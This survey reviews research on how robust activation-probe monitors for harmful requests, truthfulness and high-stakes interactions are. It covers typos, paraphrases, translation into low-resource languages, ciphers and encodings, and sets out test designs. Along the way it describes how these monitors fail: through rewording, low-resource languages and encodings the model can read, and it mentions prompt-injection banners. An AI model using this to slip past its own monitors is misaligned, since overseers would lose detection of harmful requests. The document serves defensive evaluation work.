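Typing errors lowered this probe's performance much less than a change of dataset did. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) proposes a test called leave-one-dataset-out, in which a developer trains a probe on all datasets but one and tests it on the one left out. David and colleagues applied this test to their own probes. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless texts, the original design had an average recall of 38.9% at 1% false positives, without any typing errors. Recall had been 97.4% when the training data included texts from every dataset.

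Reading after added text raised the average to 47.2%. Typing errors then lowered it by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 for the original design, so on unfamiliar data reading after added text was no longer more robust to them. The results behind these averages varied widely. The original design caught 93.5% of malicious texts in one dataset and 0.5% in another, where typing errors could hardly lower the rate further. On the two datasets where the original design worked best, typing errors reduced its detection rate by 8 and 11 points, close to the original loss of 12.

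The datasets also differ in topic, length and format, so this test does not isolate the effect of wording. Isolating it requires rewording the same texts.

### Rewriting true and false statements

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, did this with statements that are true or false. They used four collections, ranging from simple facts about cities and animals to exam questions paired with a right or wrong answer, and ten models from four families. They changed the statements in five ways:

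- typos, with one to five character edits per statement
- stray punctuation marks, from one every 25 characters to one every 5
- "Yoda" word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- negation, which reverses whether a statement is true
- translation into French and Spanish.

They measured how unfamiliar each version was to a model by its perplexity. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gives the *i*-th token a probability of *p*<sub>*i*</sub> after seeing the earlier ones, then

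perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*<sub>*i*</sub>).

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Haller and colleagues then fitted a line to show how AUROC changed as perplexity rose.

For Llama 3.1 8B, probes on the simple facts started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as typos, stray punctuation and unusual word order made the statements less familiar. The decline was steepest for the exam questions, and it was no gentler when Haller and colleagues kept only those that the model answered correctly in a standard test. Of the models tested, the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest decline, while the slopes for Gemma 3 4B were all close to zero. The slopes can be used to rank these conditions, but they can't be converted into miss rates.

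The design differs from the one in *Latent Undertow* because Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each changed version of the statements. They were therefore measuring whether true and false statements could still be separated at all. An existing probe might do worse, because a change in the direction would also reduce its performance. The falls in AUROC show that refitting a probe would not fully restore performance, at least at the same layer. They chose each layer using the original statements, so a different layer might have worked better on the changed ones.

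The model itself may have lost some ability to tell true from false. Haller and colleagues also asked each model whether a statement was correct and measured the probability it gave to that answer. On the simple facts, this measure declined faster than either kind of probe. Typos may do more damage to a short factual statement than to a harmful request, because the statement can depend on a single name, whereas the intent of a request is usually clear from several words.

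Negation, by contrast, did not change the AUROC of the refitted probes, even though Marks and Tegmark had found that the directions for plain and negated statements can be nearly perpendicular. So if an existing truth probe fails on negated statements, refitting it on some of them should help.

Haller and colleagues did not test paraphrases. They note that it is hard to automate rewording that preserves the meaning and still makes a text much less familiar to the model.

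### Two paraphrase tests with opposite results

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, tested probes on paraphrases, and the probes failed almost completely. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible but wrong answers. The probes had to tell from the activations which version had produced them. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions.

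On the original wording, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.9997. Zolfaghari then reworded 106 held-out questions in three ways, by replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating them into another language and back. AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model and every kind of paraphrase. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on the surface wording of the questions.

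Other results from the same study make this conclusion less certain. For four of the five models, the probes worked almost perfectly without refitting on MMLU, a collection of exam questions about other subjects. It would be strange for a direction to work on new questions about new subjects but fail when a few words are replaced. The three kinds of paraphrase also reduced the probes' performance by almost the same amount, although replacing words is usually a milder change than rewriting a sentence.

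Both results could have a cause unrelated to wording. Zolfaghari fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Zolfaghari acknowledges that these extra weights may have had different settings in the paraphrase test than in the main experiment, because the original computing environment was lost. Fine-tuning can itself change activations in ways a probe detects. In a control experiment, probes could separate two versions of a model with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 even though their fine-tuning data had nothing to do with honesty. The direction separating these versions was nearly perpendicular to the honesty direction, so this effect probably does not explain all of the original separation. But if the models in the paraphrase test were fine-tuned differently, a probe might have failed on them even with the original wording.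 Testing the same models on the original versions of the 106 questions would settle this.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report a much better result. They gave models questions with correct and incorrect answers and trained probes to tell the two apart. In their paraphrase test on Qwen2-7B, probes trained on the original answers to some TruthfulQA questions reached an AUROC of 0.926 on varied answers to other questions.

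However, this test barely changed the text. Each answer appeared in its original form and in four others that put a fixed phrase such as "Simply put" in front of the same wording. The probe read the last token, which was the same in all five forms and came a whole answer after the added phrase. The effect of a typo fades quickly, so a small change that far from the readout position should also have little effect.

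On original answers to unseen questions, the probe for this model had an AUROC of 0.94, so the added phrases lowered it by at most 0.02. Cho and colleagues report a 7.2% drop because they compare against 0.998, the AUROC on the answers used for training.

| | Zolfaghari | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe separates | Two fine-tuned versions of a model | Correct and incorrect answers given to one model |
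| What changes | Wording of the question | A phrase before the answer |
| Activations read | Average over all tokens | Last token of the answer |
| Models in the paraphrase test | Five | One |
| AUROC after the change | 0.52–0.59 | 0.926 |

The two results therefore don't contradict each other. Cho and colleagues show that a correctness probe can ignore an introductory phrase, but they don't show that it can handle a reworded answer. Zolfaghari did test actual paraphrases, but other differences between the experiments may have caused some or all of the loss.

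Cho and colleagues' probes did much worse on different kinds of questions. When they trained only on TruthfulQA and tested on three other datasets, the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On a fourth, HaluEval, it was between 0.18 and 0.47, so the probes mostly ranked wrong answers above right ones. Probes both trained and tested on HaluEval scored about 0.98 or more. The models did represent correctness on HaluEval, but along a different direction from the one for TruthfulQA, with a cosine similarity of only 0.08 between the two.

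Training on several datasets at once partly fixed the problem. For five instruction-tuned models, it raised the average AUROC on a dataset left out of training to between 0.73 and 0.91, but it barely helped the smallest GPT-2 model.

### Trigger words and instructional form

A probe's training data can let it rely on wording. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes for malicious requests mainly learn two superficial patterns: trigger words common in harmful requests, and instructional form, the way such requests are phrased and structured.

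They first trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, reading the last token in the last layer. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy on held-out examples from the same datasets was at least 98.8%, but the probes caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. A strict threshold does not explain these misses, because the probes also flagged 5% to 21% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another collection of everyday requests.

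The form of the requests is a likely explanation. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, so a probe could do well on this training data partly by telling questions from instructions. HarmBench and AdvBench contain mostly instructions, which makes them similar in form to the harmless training examples. This can't be the full explanation, because Dolly also contains many questions and the probes passed most of them.

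Wang and colleagues tested their explanation in three experiments. The first compared the probes with Naive Bayes classifiers that used only n-grams, meaning single words and sequences of two or three words. The classifiers reached accuracies of 84% to 100%, mostly over 95%, on the same kind of in-distribution test. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to separate the datasets, much as Schwarz found for another broad test. This does not show that the probes rely on vocabulary, since two classifiers can reach the same results for different reasons. Wang and colleagues also made this comparison only on data from the training datasets, not on the unfamiliar datasets where the probes failed.

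The second experiment is stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned requests. When GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The topic was harmless in both versions, so the original phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms.

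For the third, they used the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

The second and third experiments measured false alarms. A probe that treats certain phrasing as a sign of harm will probably also miss harmful requests with different phrasing, and the results on HarmBench and AdvBench fit that prediction. But Wang and colleagues did not reword the harmful requests and count how many the probes missed. Mishra and colleagues came closer to such a test. They found that the score at the end of the instruction was much worse at ranking reworded harmful requests.

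More varied training data can reduce this dependence. Wang and colleagues and David and colleagues both trained probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on some of the same datasets:

| Training data | Recall on HarmBench | Recall on AdvBench | False positives on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions (Wang and colleagues) | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval (Wang and colleagues) | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
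| All of the 29 datasets except the one tested (David and colleagues) | 43.0% | 96.0% | 0.2% |

The probes with broader training data caught more harmful requests and raised fewer false alarms. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and thresholds differed. David and colleagues' training data also included datasets similar to the test sets. For example, their probe was trained on HarmBench before it was tested on AdvBench. Even so, it missed more than half of the requests in HarmBench.

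A simple control can show whether a probe is reacting to the form of a text. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes tests on AI agents in which a banner with malicious instructions was laid over some inputs. The AUROC for separating clean from attacked inputs was high, but it was about the same when a scrambled, meaningless banner of similar appearance replaced the malicious one. The activations also did not reliably distinguish the two banners. The paper notes that the activations may still contain information about the banner's content, but the original AUROC is not evidence that they do.

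### Jokes and serious matters in everyday talk

Rewording can also change a text's tone or context. In a post about their paper *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) describe misses caused by such changes. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise high-stakes interactions, in which a wrong answer from the model could cause real harm.

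McKenzie and colleagues tried to prevent their probes for high-stakes situations from relying on trigger words. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples set in fields such as healthcare and finance. The researchers then trained a classifier on the words alone and removed the examples it was most confident about, many of which contained words like "emergency" or "trivial". On test data from other sources, including medical transcripts and conversations about mental health, the best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. At 1% false positives, however, they caught only about 43% of high-stakes cases. Llama-70B caught about 55% when prompted to classify the same texts.

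When they looked for weaknesses by hand, they found two kinds of miss. The probe's score dropped for jokes about serious topics and for serious content within an otherwise harmless context. Trigger words also still caused false alarms, such as when the probe flagged a message about taking a food delivery through the emergency exit. Their post gives examples of these failures but no rates, so it is unclear how much each kind of miss contributes to the overall miss rate.

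To measure the effect of humour, a tester first has to decide which jokes are high-stakes. Someone who jokes about chest pain may be ill or just joking, and role-play raises a similar difficulty for deception probes. One solution is to change only the tone and keep the facts that determine the stakes, such as the symptoms and how long they have lasted. Human readers can then judge whether the joking version still calls for the same care.

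To test whether a probe detects serious content in a harmless context, the tester can keep the serious sentence unchanged and vary the text around it. Adding ordinary sentences can dilute the signal in a probe that averages over the whole text, but it can also change the meaning. For example, a description of an overdose is less urgent if the next sentence says it comes from a novel. The surrounding text should therefore be everyday material that doesn't make the serious sentence fictional or hypothetical.

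The probes also consistently estimated the stakes as lower than GPT-4o's labels did. Resetting the threshold could correct this if the shift is uniform, but not if jokes lower only the scores of high-stakes messages.

Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe will run to the training data raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. An operator whose users often joke about serious problems, or mention them in passing, would need to include such messages among the examples and measure recall on them separately.

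## Testing on translated text

Most of the probes described so far were trained only on English, so a request in Swahili or Amharic produces activations unlike any in their training data. If such a probe misses a harmful request, the model may not represent the harm in that language, or it may represent the harm but the probe's score falls below a threshold set on English. Resetting the threshold fixes only the second problem, and studies published in 2026 have reached different conclusions about which problem is more common.

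The dispute began with PolyRefuse, a dataset that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* by machine-translating harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. For each language, they computed a refusal direction as the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The directions were roughly parallel, and removing the English one from a model's activations also stopped most refusals in the other languages.

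However, the two classes formed less distinct clusters outside English. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score. If an activation lies at an average distance *a* from its own class and *b* from the other class, its silhouette is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), and the score is the average over all activations. The score for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.50 in English and 0.22 to 0.32 in four other languages. They concluded that weak separation helps explain why models answer harmful requests in some languages that they would refuse in English.

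A linear probe can work well even when the silhouette score is low, because the score uses distances across all dimensions and the probe uses only one direction. Suppose two classes lie 4 standard deviations apart along one direction and vary equally in 4,095 others. Their silhouette score would be about 0.001, but a probe along that direction would have an AUROC of 0.998.

### Evidence that the scores shift

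Aziz and colleagues measured separation along a single direction. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped these by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. Ten languages with more than 1% counted as high-resource. The six with less than 0.1% were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts. The table shows how often three models refused the harmful ones:

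| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

Aziz and colleagues then computed one harmfulness direction per model from pooled data for the ten high-resource languages. In most of the 23 languages, this direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores on average. Adding the direction to Qwen's activations made it refuse many more of these prompts, though this required a larger addition than in high-resource languages. These results are consistent with a model representing the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal.

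To correct the threshold, they scored a few harmful and harmless examples in the target language and chose the threshold with the highest F1, which is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false positives + misses).

Suppose a probe's threshold, set on high-resource languages, is 2, and in Khmer two harmless examples score 0.1 and 0.4 while two harmful ones score 0.9 and 1.3. The old threshold misses both harmful examples. Any threshold between 0.4 and 0.9 classifies all four correctly without changing the probe's direction.

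One or two examples per class often improved F1 on unseen prompts, especially for Qwen and Llama. With so few examples, moving the threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction. Moving the threshold requires estimating only one number, instead of the thousands in a new direction.

The most effective version used 32 target-language examples per class and ten directions instead of one. It also added those examples to the classifier's training data, so it partly refitted the classifier as well as recalibrating it. It still missed about 15% of harmful prompts in low-resource languages on Qwen, 9% on Gemma and 32% on Llama.

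Aziz and colleagues used this classifier to steer the models. They added the harmfulness direction when the classifier flagged a prompt and removed it otherwise. Refusal of harmful low-resource prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. For Llama, the improvement depended on the target-language examples. Before steering, Llama refused harmful prompts 26.6 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Steering with a classifier trained only on high-resource languages narrowed that gap to 19.0 points, while adding the 32 target-language examples per class to the training data widened it to 41.5.

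A monitor can be useful even where steering fails. On Amharic prompts, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful requests to Qwen. For 52.1% of all harmful requests, the classifier flagged the request and the model was steered but still did not refuse. An operator who only needs the flag would have caught those cases.

Choosing a threshold for F1 does not fix the false-positive rate. If an operator instead set the threshold at the highest score among 32 harmless examples, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. A few dozen examples are enough to show that scores have shifted, but too few to set a strict threshold.

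### Evidence that separation is lost

The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are everyday instructions from Alpaca, which differ from the harmful prompts in topic and vocabulary. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) argue that this difference made separation look better preserved than it was. They trained logistic regression probes on English activations and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. They compared easy negatives, which were Alpaca instructions set against harmful requests from AdvBench, with hard negatives from XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. Each comparison had 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

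The table gives the AUROC for the two models they tested:

| Language | Resource level | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
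| Vietnamese | medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On Qwen, switching from easy to hard negatives lowered AUROC by 0.003 in English and by an average of 0.276 in the three low-resource languages. Changing the threshold cannot raise AUROC. If scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, and the threshold were reset for each language to give 5% false positives, recall would be about 31% at an AUROC of 0.79 and about 8% at 0.561.

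Balani and Panda describe their hard test set inconsistently. They say that their 200 harmful prompts are XSTest's contrast set, but then call that set safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) describe 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 contrasts, which are unsafe prompts made by changing the safe ones as little as possible.

The numbers fit the correct use of XSTest, with the 200 contrasts labelled harmful and the 250 safe prompts harmless. The English AUROC of 0.997 on unseen prompts also suggests the labels were correct, since a harm probe could hardly separate two sets of safe requests so well. The mistake is probably only in the description, but anyone repeating the test should check the labels first.

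### Translation quality and tokenisation

Bad translations could also cause the drop. Balani and Panda checked by translating the hard prompts back into English and scoring them against the originals with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. Three languages scored about 68, but AUROC on Qwen fell by 0.208 for Telugu, 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese. After controlling for chrF, resource level still correlated with the drop, at 0.70 on Qwen and 0.71 on Aya.

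This control can miss important translation errors, because whether an XSTest prompt is harmful often depends on a single word. One safe prompt is "How do I make my wife explode with laughter?" A word-for-word translation might describe a real explosion, and translating it back could restore the English idiom and give a high chrF score. Both models also received the same translations, so agreement between them does not rule out translation errors.

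Such errors probably can't explain the whole drop. Homonyms and figures of speech account for 50 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Even if translation ruined all 50 and each scored higher than every harmful prompt, the AUROC would still be 0.80 if the rest were ranked perfectly. On Qwen, Swahili and Telugu are close to that, but Amharic is far below it. Native speakers would need to read the translated prompts to find out how many had changed meaning.

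Another possible cause is the tokeniser, which splits text in some languages into many small pieces. Balani and Panda counted tokens per word of the English original, a ratio they call fertility. On Qwen it ranged from 1.07 in Mandarin to 8.19 in Telugu. Fertility correlated with the drop at 0.59 on Qwen and 0.72 on Aya. Hindi was an exception. On Qwen it had more tokens per word than Amharic (5.34 against 5.16), but its drop was only 0.069.

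Nine languages are too few to separate these explanations. Controlling for both chrF and fertility reduced the correlation between resource level and the drop to 0.28 on Qwen and 0.42 on Aya, and neither was statistically significant. Fertility wasn't significant either once resource level was included. Only three of the nine languages were low-resource, and Amharic had both the worst translations and the largest drop.

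### Other limits of the hard-negative test

Balani and Panda tested the probe on translations of the same English prompts they had used to train it. French activations probably stay close to the English ones, so the probe may have done well in French partly because it was trained on the same requests. It also did well on unseen English prompts, which means it had learned more than individual requests. The overlap would tend to raise the scores in other languages, so it cannot explain the collapse in Amharic, but it may exaggerate the contrast between high-resource and low-resource languages.

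The probe also read the last token of the prompt with the chat template applied. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the template reflect whether the model is about to refuse more than whether the request is harmful. Models refuse less often in low-resource languages, so part of the drop in AUROC may come from a weaker tendency to refuse.

Balani and Panda never refitted the probe in the target languages, so their results show only that the English direction often fails to separate hard cases in Amharic. The model may still represent the harm along a different direction, or more clearly at a different layer.

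### How much of the English direction survives

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) compared directions across languages. They translated harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and wrote a second version of each question, adapted to local usage and culture.

Their measure compares *r*<sub>en</sub>, the difference of means between harmful and safe prompts in English, with *r*<sub>ℓ</sub>, the same difference in another language:

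retained component = 100% × (*r*<sub>ℓ</sub> · *r*<sub>en</sub>) / (*r*<sub>en</sub> · *r*<sub>en</sub>).

The retained component is the gap between harmful and safe prompts in another language, measured along the English direction, as a percentage of the gap in English. It equals the cosine similarity of the two languages' directions, *r*<sub>ℓ</sub> and *r*<sub>en</sub>, multiplied by the length of *r*<sub>ℓ</sub> divided by the length of *r*<sub>en</sub>. For Swahili on Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity was 0.46 and *r*<sub>ℓ</sub> was 59% as long as *r*<sub>en</sub>, so the retained component was 27%.

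That was by far the highest result. The table shows the retained component for both versions of the questions, with the literal translations first:

| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

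AUROC can be high even when the retained component is small, provided it is positive. AUROC depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of scores within each class, while the retained component doesn't account for that spread. Suppose the gap is 10 in English and 1 in Twi, so the retained component is 10%. If Twi scores in each class have a standard deviation of 0.25, the classes are 4 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is 0.998. If the standard deviation is 1, the AUROC is only 0.76. In both cases, a threshold set on English would probably miss nearly every harmful request in Twi.

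This argument doesn't cover the negative values, which mean that the average harmful prompt scored below the average safe one. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Swahili and Amharic on Qwen2.5-7B, at almost the same depth in the model, and found that harmful prompts generally scored higher than safe ones.

The choice of safe prompts may explain the disagreement. Oppong and colleagues took them from different datasets for different languages, including a collection of parallel English and Twi sentences for Twi. Their harmful and safe prompts therefore also differ in topic and format, in ways that vary between languages. This can make directions look less similar than they are, so the design probably understates transfer. PolyRefuse uses translations of the same prompts in every language, so any difference in topic or format between the two classes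 carries over from English. A probe that relies on such a difference will seem to transfer well, so this design probably overstates transfer.

Adapting the questions to local usage had little effect on the retained component, but some adaptations were small. In one Swahili question about opening a fake bank account, the two versions differ only in the word for "fake". The result is weak evidence about the effect of slang or euphemisms that a model may not know.

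The model may not have understood the language of some prompts. When Oppong and colleagues asked Qwen a question in Twi, it replied in French that the text seemed to be Wolof. Mistral answered an Amharic question with strings that were not real words. A model can't represent harm that depends on a sentence's meaning if it doesn't understand the sentence, so neither recalibrating nor refitting the probe would help in these cases.

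### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the PolyRefuse experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Removing a refusal direction can raise compliance only slightly when it is already near 100%, so Ivanova corrected for this ceiling:

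Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before).

A Δ of 1 means that removing the direction eliminated all refusals. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 97.7%, which gives a Δ of (0.977 − 0.879)/(1 − 0.879), or about 0.81. In Tajik, Δ was about 0.89. The few refusals in these languages therefore depended largely on the English direction.

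Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts worked much less well. Removing the Tajik direction did not change compliance in Tajik, and removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more Bashkir requests. A direction computed in a language where the model almost never refuses may contain little information about refusal. The Belarusian direction worked nearly as well as the English one on most languages, so a low-resource language can still yield a useful direction.

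The layer with the best match to English also varied by language. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, where Ivanova had extracted the English direction. The two were most similar at about layers 35 to 40. For Tajik, the best match was at about layers 20 to 25. A probe fixed at the best layer for English could miss a signal that appears at a different layer in another language. But Ivanova tested only one model and measured refusal, not how well a probe detects harm. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Persian, without native speakers of the three target languages, and was least confident about Bashkir.

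### Lost information or a different direction

Refitting can help a related kind of detector, classifiers trained on activations to predict whether a model's answer is wrong. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested such classifiers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* The models answered far fewer questions correctly in the low-resource languages, but classifiers trained and tested in the same language lost much less accuracy. Classifiers trained only on English transferred poorly, and adding examples from the target language to the training data largely closed the gap.

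The activations therefore contained the information in every language, even though a classifier trained on English could not use it well. The same may be true of harm in Amharic or Telugu, but predicting wrong answers is a different task, and each classifier was trained on about 2,000 examples in its own language. None of the five studies of harm and refusal refitted a probe on hard negatives in a low-resource language, which would show whether the information is missing or lies along a different direction.

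The evidence so far suggests that translation shifts a probe's scores in tests where the harmless requests are clearly unlike the harmful ones. When the requests are similar, the English direction separates the two classes poorly in some low-resource languages. An operator who has tested only clearly different requests therefore can't assume that a new threshold will be enough.

### Testing a probe in a new language

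A tester should start with English requests that the probe was not trained on, translate them, and have native speakers correct the translations. The speakers should check that each request keeps its meaning, sounds natural, and is as harmful or harmless where the language is spoken as it was in English. Datta and colleagues checked 50 translations for each combination of language and question type, and found between 80% and 96% of them correct. Most of the errors were minor spelling variations. But if translation made 10% of the harmful requests harmless, a perfect probe would appear to miss 10% of them.

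Similarity after back-translation cannot replace this check. Aziz and colleagues note that their similarity scores do not show whether a translation is natural or whether speakers would consider it harmful. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, adds that translation tends to remove slang, local euphemisms, religious and political references, and mixtures of languages. A test set therefore also needs harmful requests written from scratch by native speakers. Unchecked results can also be fragile. In Gaikwad's example, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses to 24% of one set of Yoruba prompts, but that figure rests on six responses that another model labelled and no Yoruba speaker verified.

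Each language also needs its own hard negatives. English puns and idioms rarely keep their double meaning in translation, so native speakers should write pairs of harmful and harmless requests using words that are ambiguous in their own language. They should also cover local topics. Aziz and colleagues' classifiers missed only about 5% of the harmful prompts in IndoSafety, a collection that includes harmful prompts about Indonesian religion, politics and customs. But the harmless prompts in that test were translated everyday instructions, so the result does not show whether the classifiers can distinguish a harmful question about a religious dispute from a harmless one.

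The tester then repeats the earlier tests for the cause of a miss, measuring recall with the English threshold, with a threshold reset on harmless texts in the target language, and with a probe refitted in that language. If refitting fails at every layer, the tester can check whether the model understands the requests by asking it to translate or summarise them. The tester should report AUROC on the hard negatives alongside all three recall figures.

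Setting a separate threshold for each language requires at least 299 harmless examples per language for a 1% false-positive rate, by the calculation given earlier. These examples should come from real users where possible, since translated instructions may score differently from ordinary messages. The system must also identify the language before it can choose a threshold, so messages that mix languages need a separate test.

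When harmless or harmful examples in the target language are scarce, a tester might borrow them from another low-resource language. In experiments by Aziz and colleagues, this worked almost as well for Gemma as using the target language, with an average F1 of 0.908 compared with 0.912. For Llama, F1 fell from 0.804 to 0.628. Related languages were not consistently better substitutes, so a threshold set on borrowed examples still has to be tested on at least some examples from the target language.

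## Testing on ciphers and other encodings

A probe can detect what an encoded text means only if the model decodes it, so a tester has to find out which encodings the model can read. If the model can't read a cipher, its activations hold no information about the hidden message, and changing the probe's threshold or direction won't help. Missing a message that the model does understand is a failure of the probe, which may be fixable.

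A miss is less dangerous when the model can't read the request, because it then can't answer it. A probe on the answering model therefore has an advantage over a separate safety classifier, which may be unable to read a message that the answering model understands. The advantage is smaller if the probe runs only on the request, because the model may decode the message gradually as it writes its reply.

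### Teaching a model to read a cipher

He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested the principle directly in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They used four kinds of probe for harmful biological requests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and encoded the users' messages with five ciphers that replace letters, rearrange them or turn them into numbers. The probes had AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.67. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to understand each cipher, the same probes reached 0.96 to 0.99 without retraining, close to the 0.999 that one of the probes reached on plain text.

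Only the model had changed, so the earlier failure came from the earlier model's limited ability to read the ciphers. The experiment doesn't show whether the original threshold would still have worked, because all the cipher results are AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

One model may be able to read an encoding that another can't. In tests for *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), none of the models could decode a simple letter-shift cipher, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct couldn't decode a common byte encoding either. Two larger Qwen2.5 models could read the byte encoding at least sometimes, since about a fifth of their responses to harmful requests written in it were harmful. A tester therefore has to check whether the model that the probe monitors can read an encoding, and check again after the model is updated.

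### Four outcomes for a safety classifier

*Unread or Unenforced* applies this distinction to Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion), two language models fine-tuned to label prompts safe or unsafe. When a classifier passes an encoded harmful request, it may have failed to read the request, or it may have represented the harm and still answered "safe". More training on safe/unsafe labels could fix the second failure but not the first.

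The researchers used 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and encoded each in 19 ways. Twelve of the encodings rewrite every character or byte, two change the order of letters or words, and five alter the surface of the text, for example with invisible or look-alike characters. Each encoded prompt came after a fixed sentence that named the encoding.

They fitted logistic regression probes to the classifiers' activations on the plain prompts and applied them to the encoded prompts without refitting, since a refitted probe might have relied on surface cues. They tried all 32 layers and two readout positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the whole input, and kept the combination with the highest AUROC. A prompt counted as decoded if its score exceeded those of 75% of the harmless prompts in the same encoding. Comparing each prompt with that classifier's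 verdict gives four outcomes:

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier does not block |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects harm | Blocked on content | Decoded but not blocked |
| Probe does not detect harm | Blocked without decoding | Never decoded |

If the classifier blocks encoded text without decoding it, that would suggest it reacts to how the text looks. If it decodes harmful text and doesn't block it, it represents the harm but fails to act on it.

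These labels make sense only for encodings where the probe has been shown to detect content. The researchers record the result for all other encodings as "unmeasured" rather than "never decoded", because a linear probe fitted on plain text can fail even when the classifier has decoded the message. An operator who took "unmeasured" to mean "not decoded" might add a decoding step to a classifier that could already read the text.

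### What each control removed

A permutation test is a conventional way to check that a probe performs better than chance. The researchers shuffled the harmful and harmless labels of the encoded prompts 200 times and found the best AUROC over all layers and positions each time. An encoding passed if the real labels gave a higher AUROC than at least 95% of the shuffles. Seventeen encodings passed for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard.

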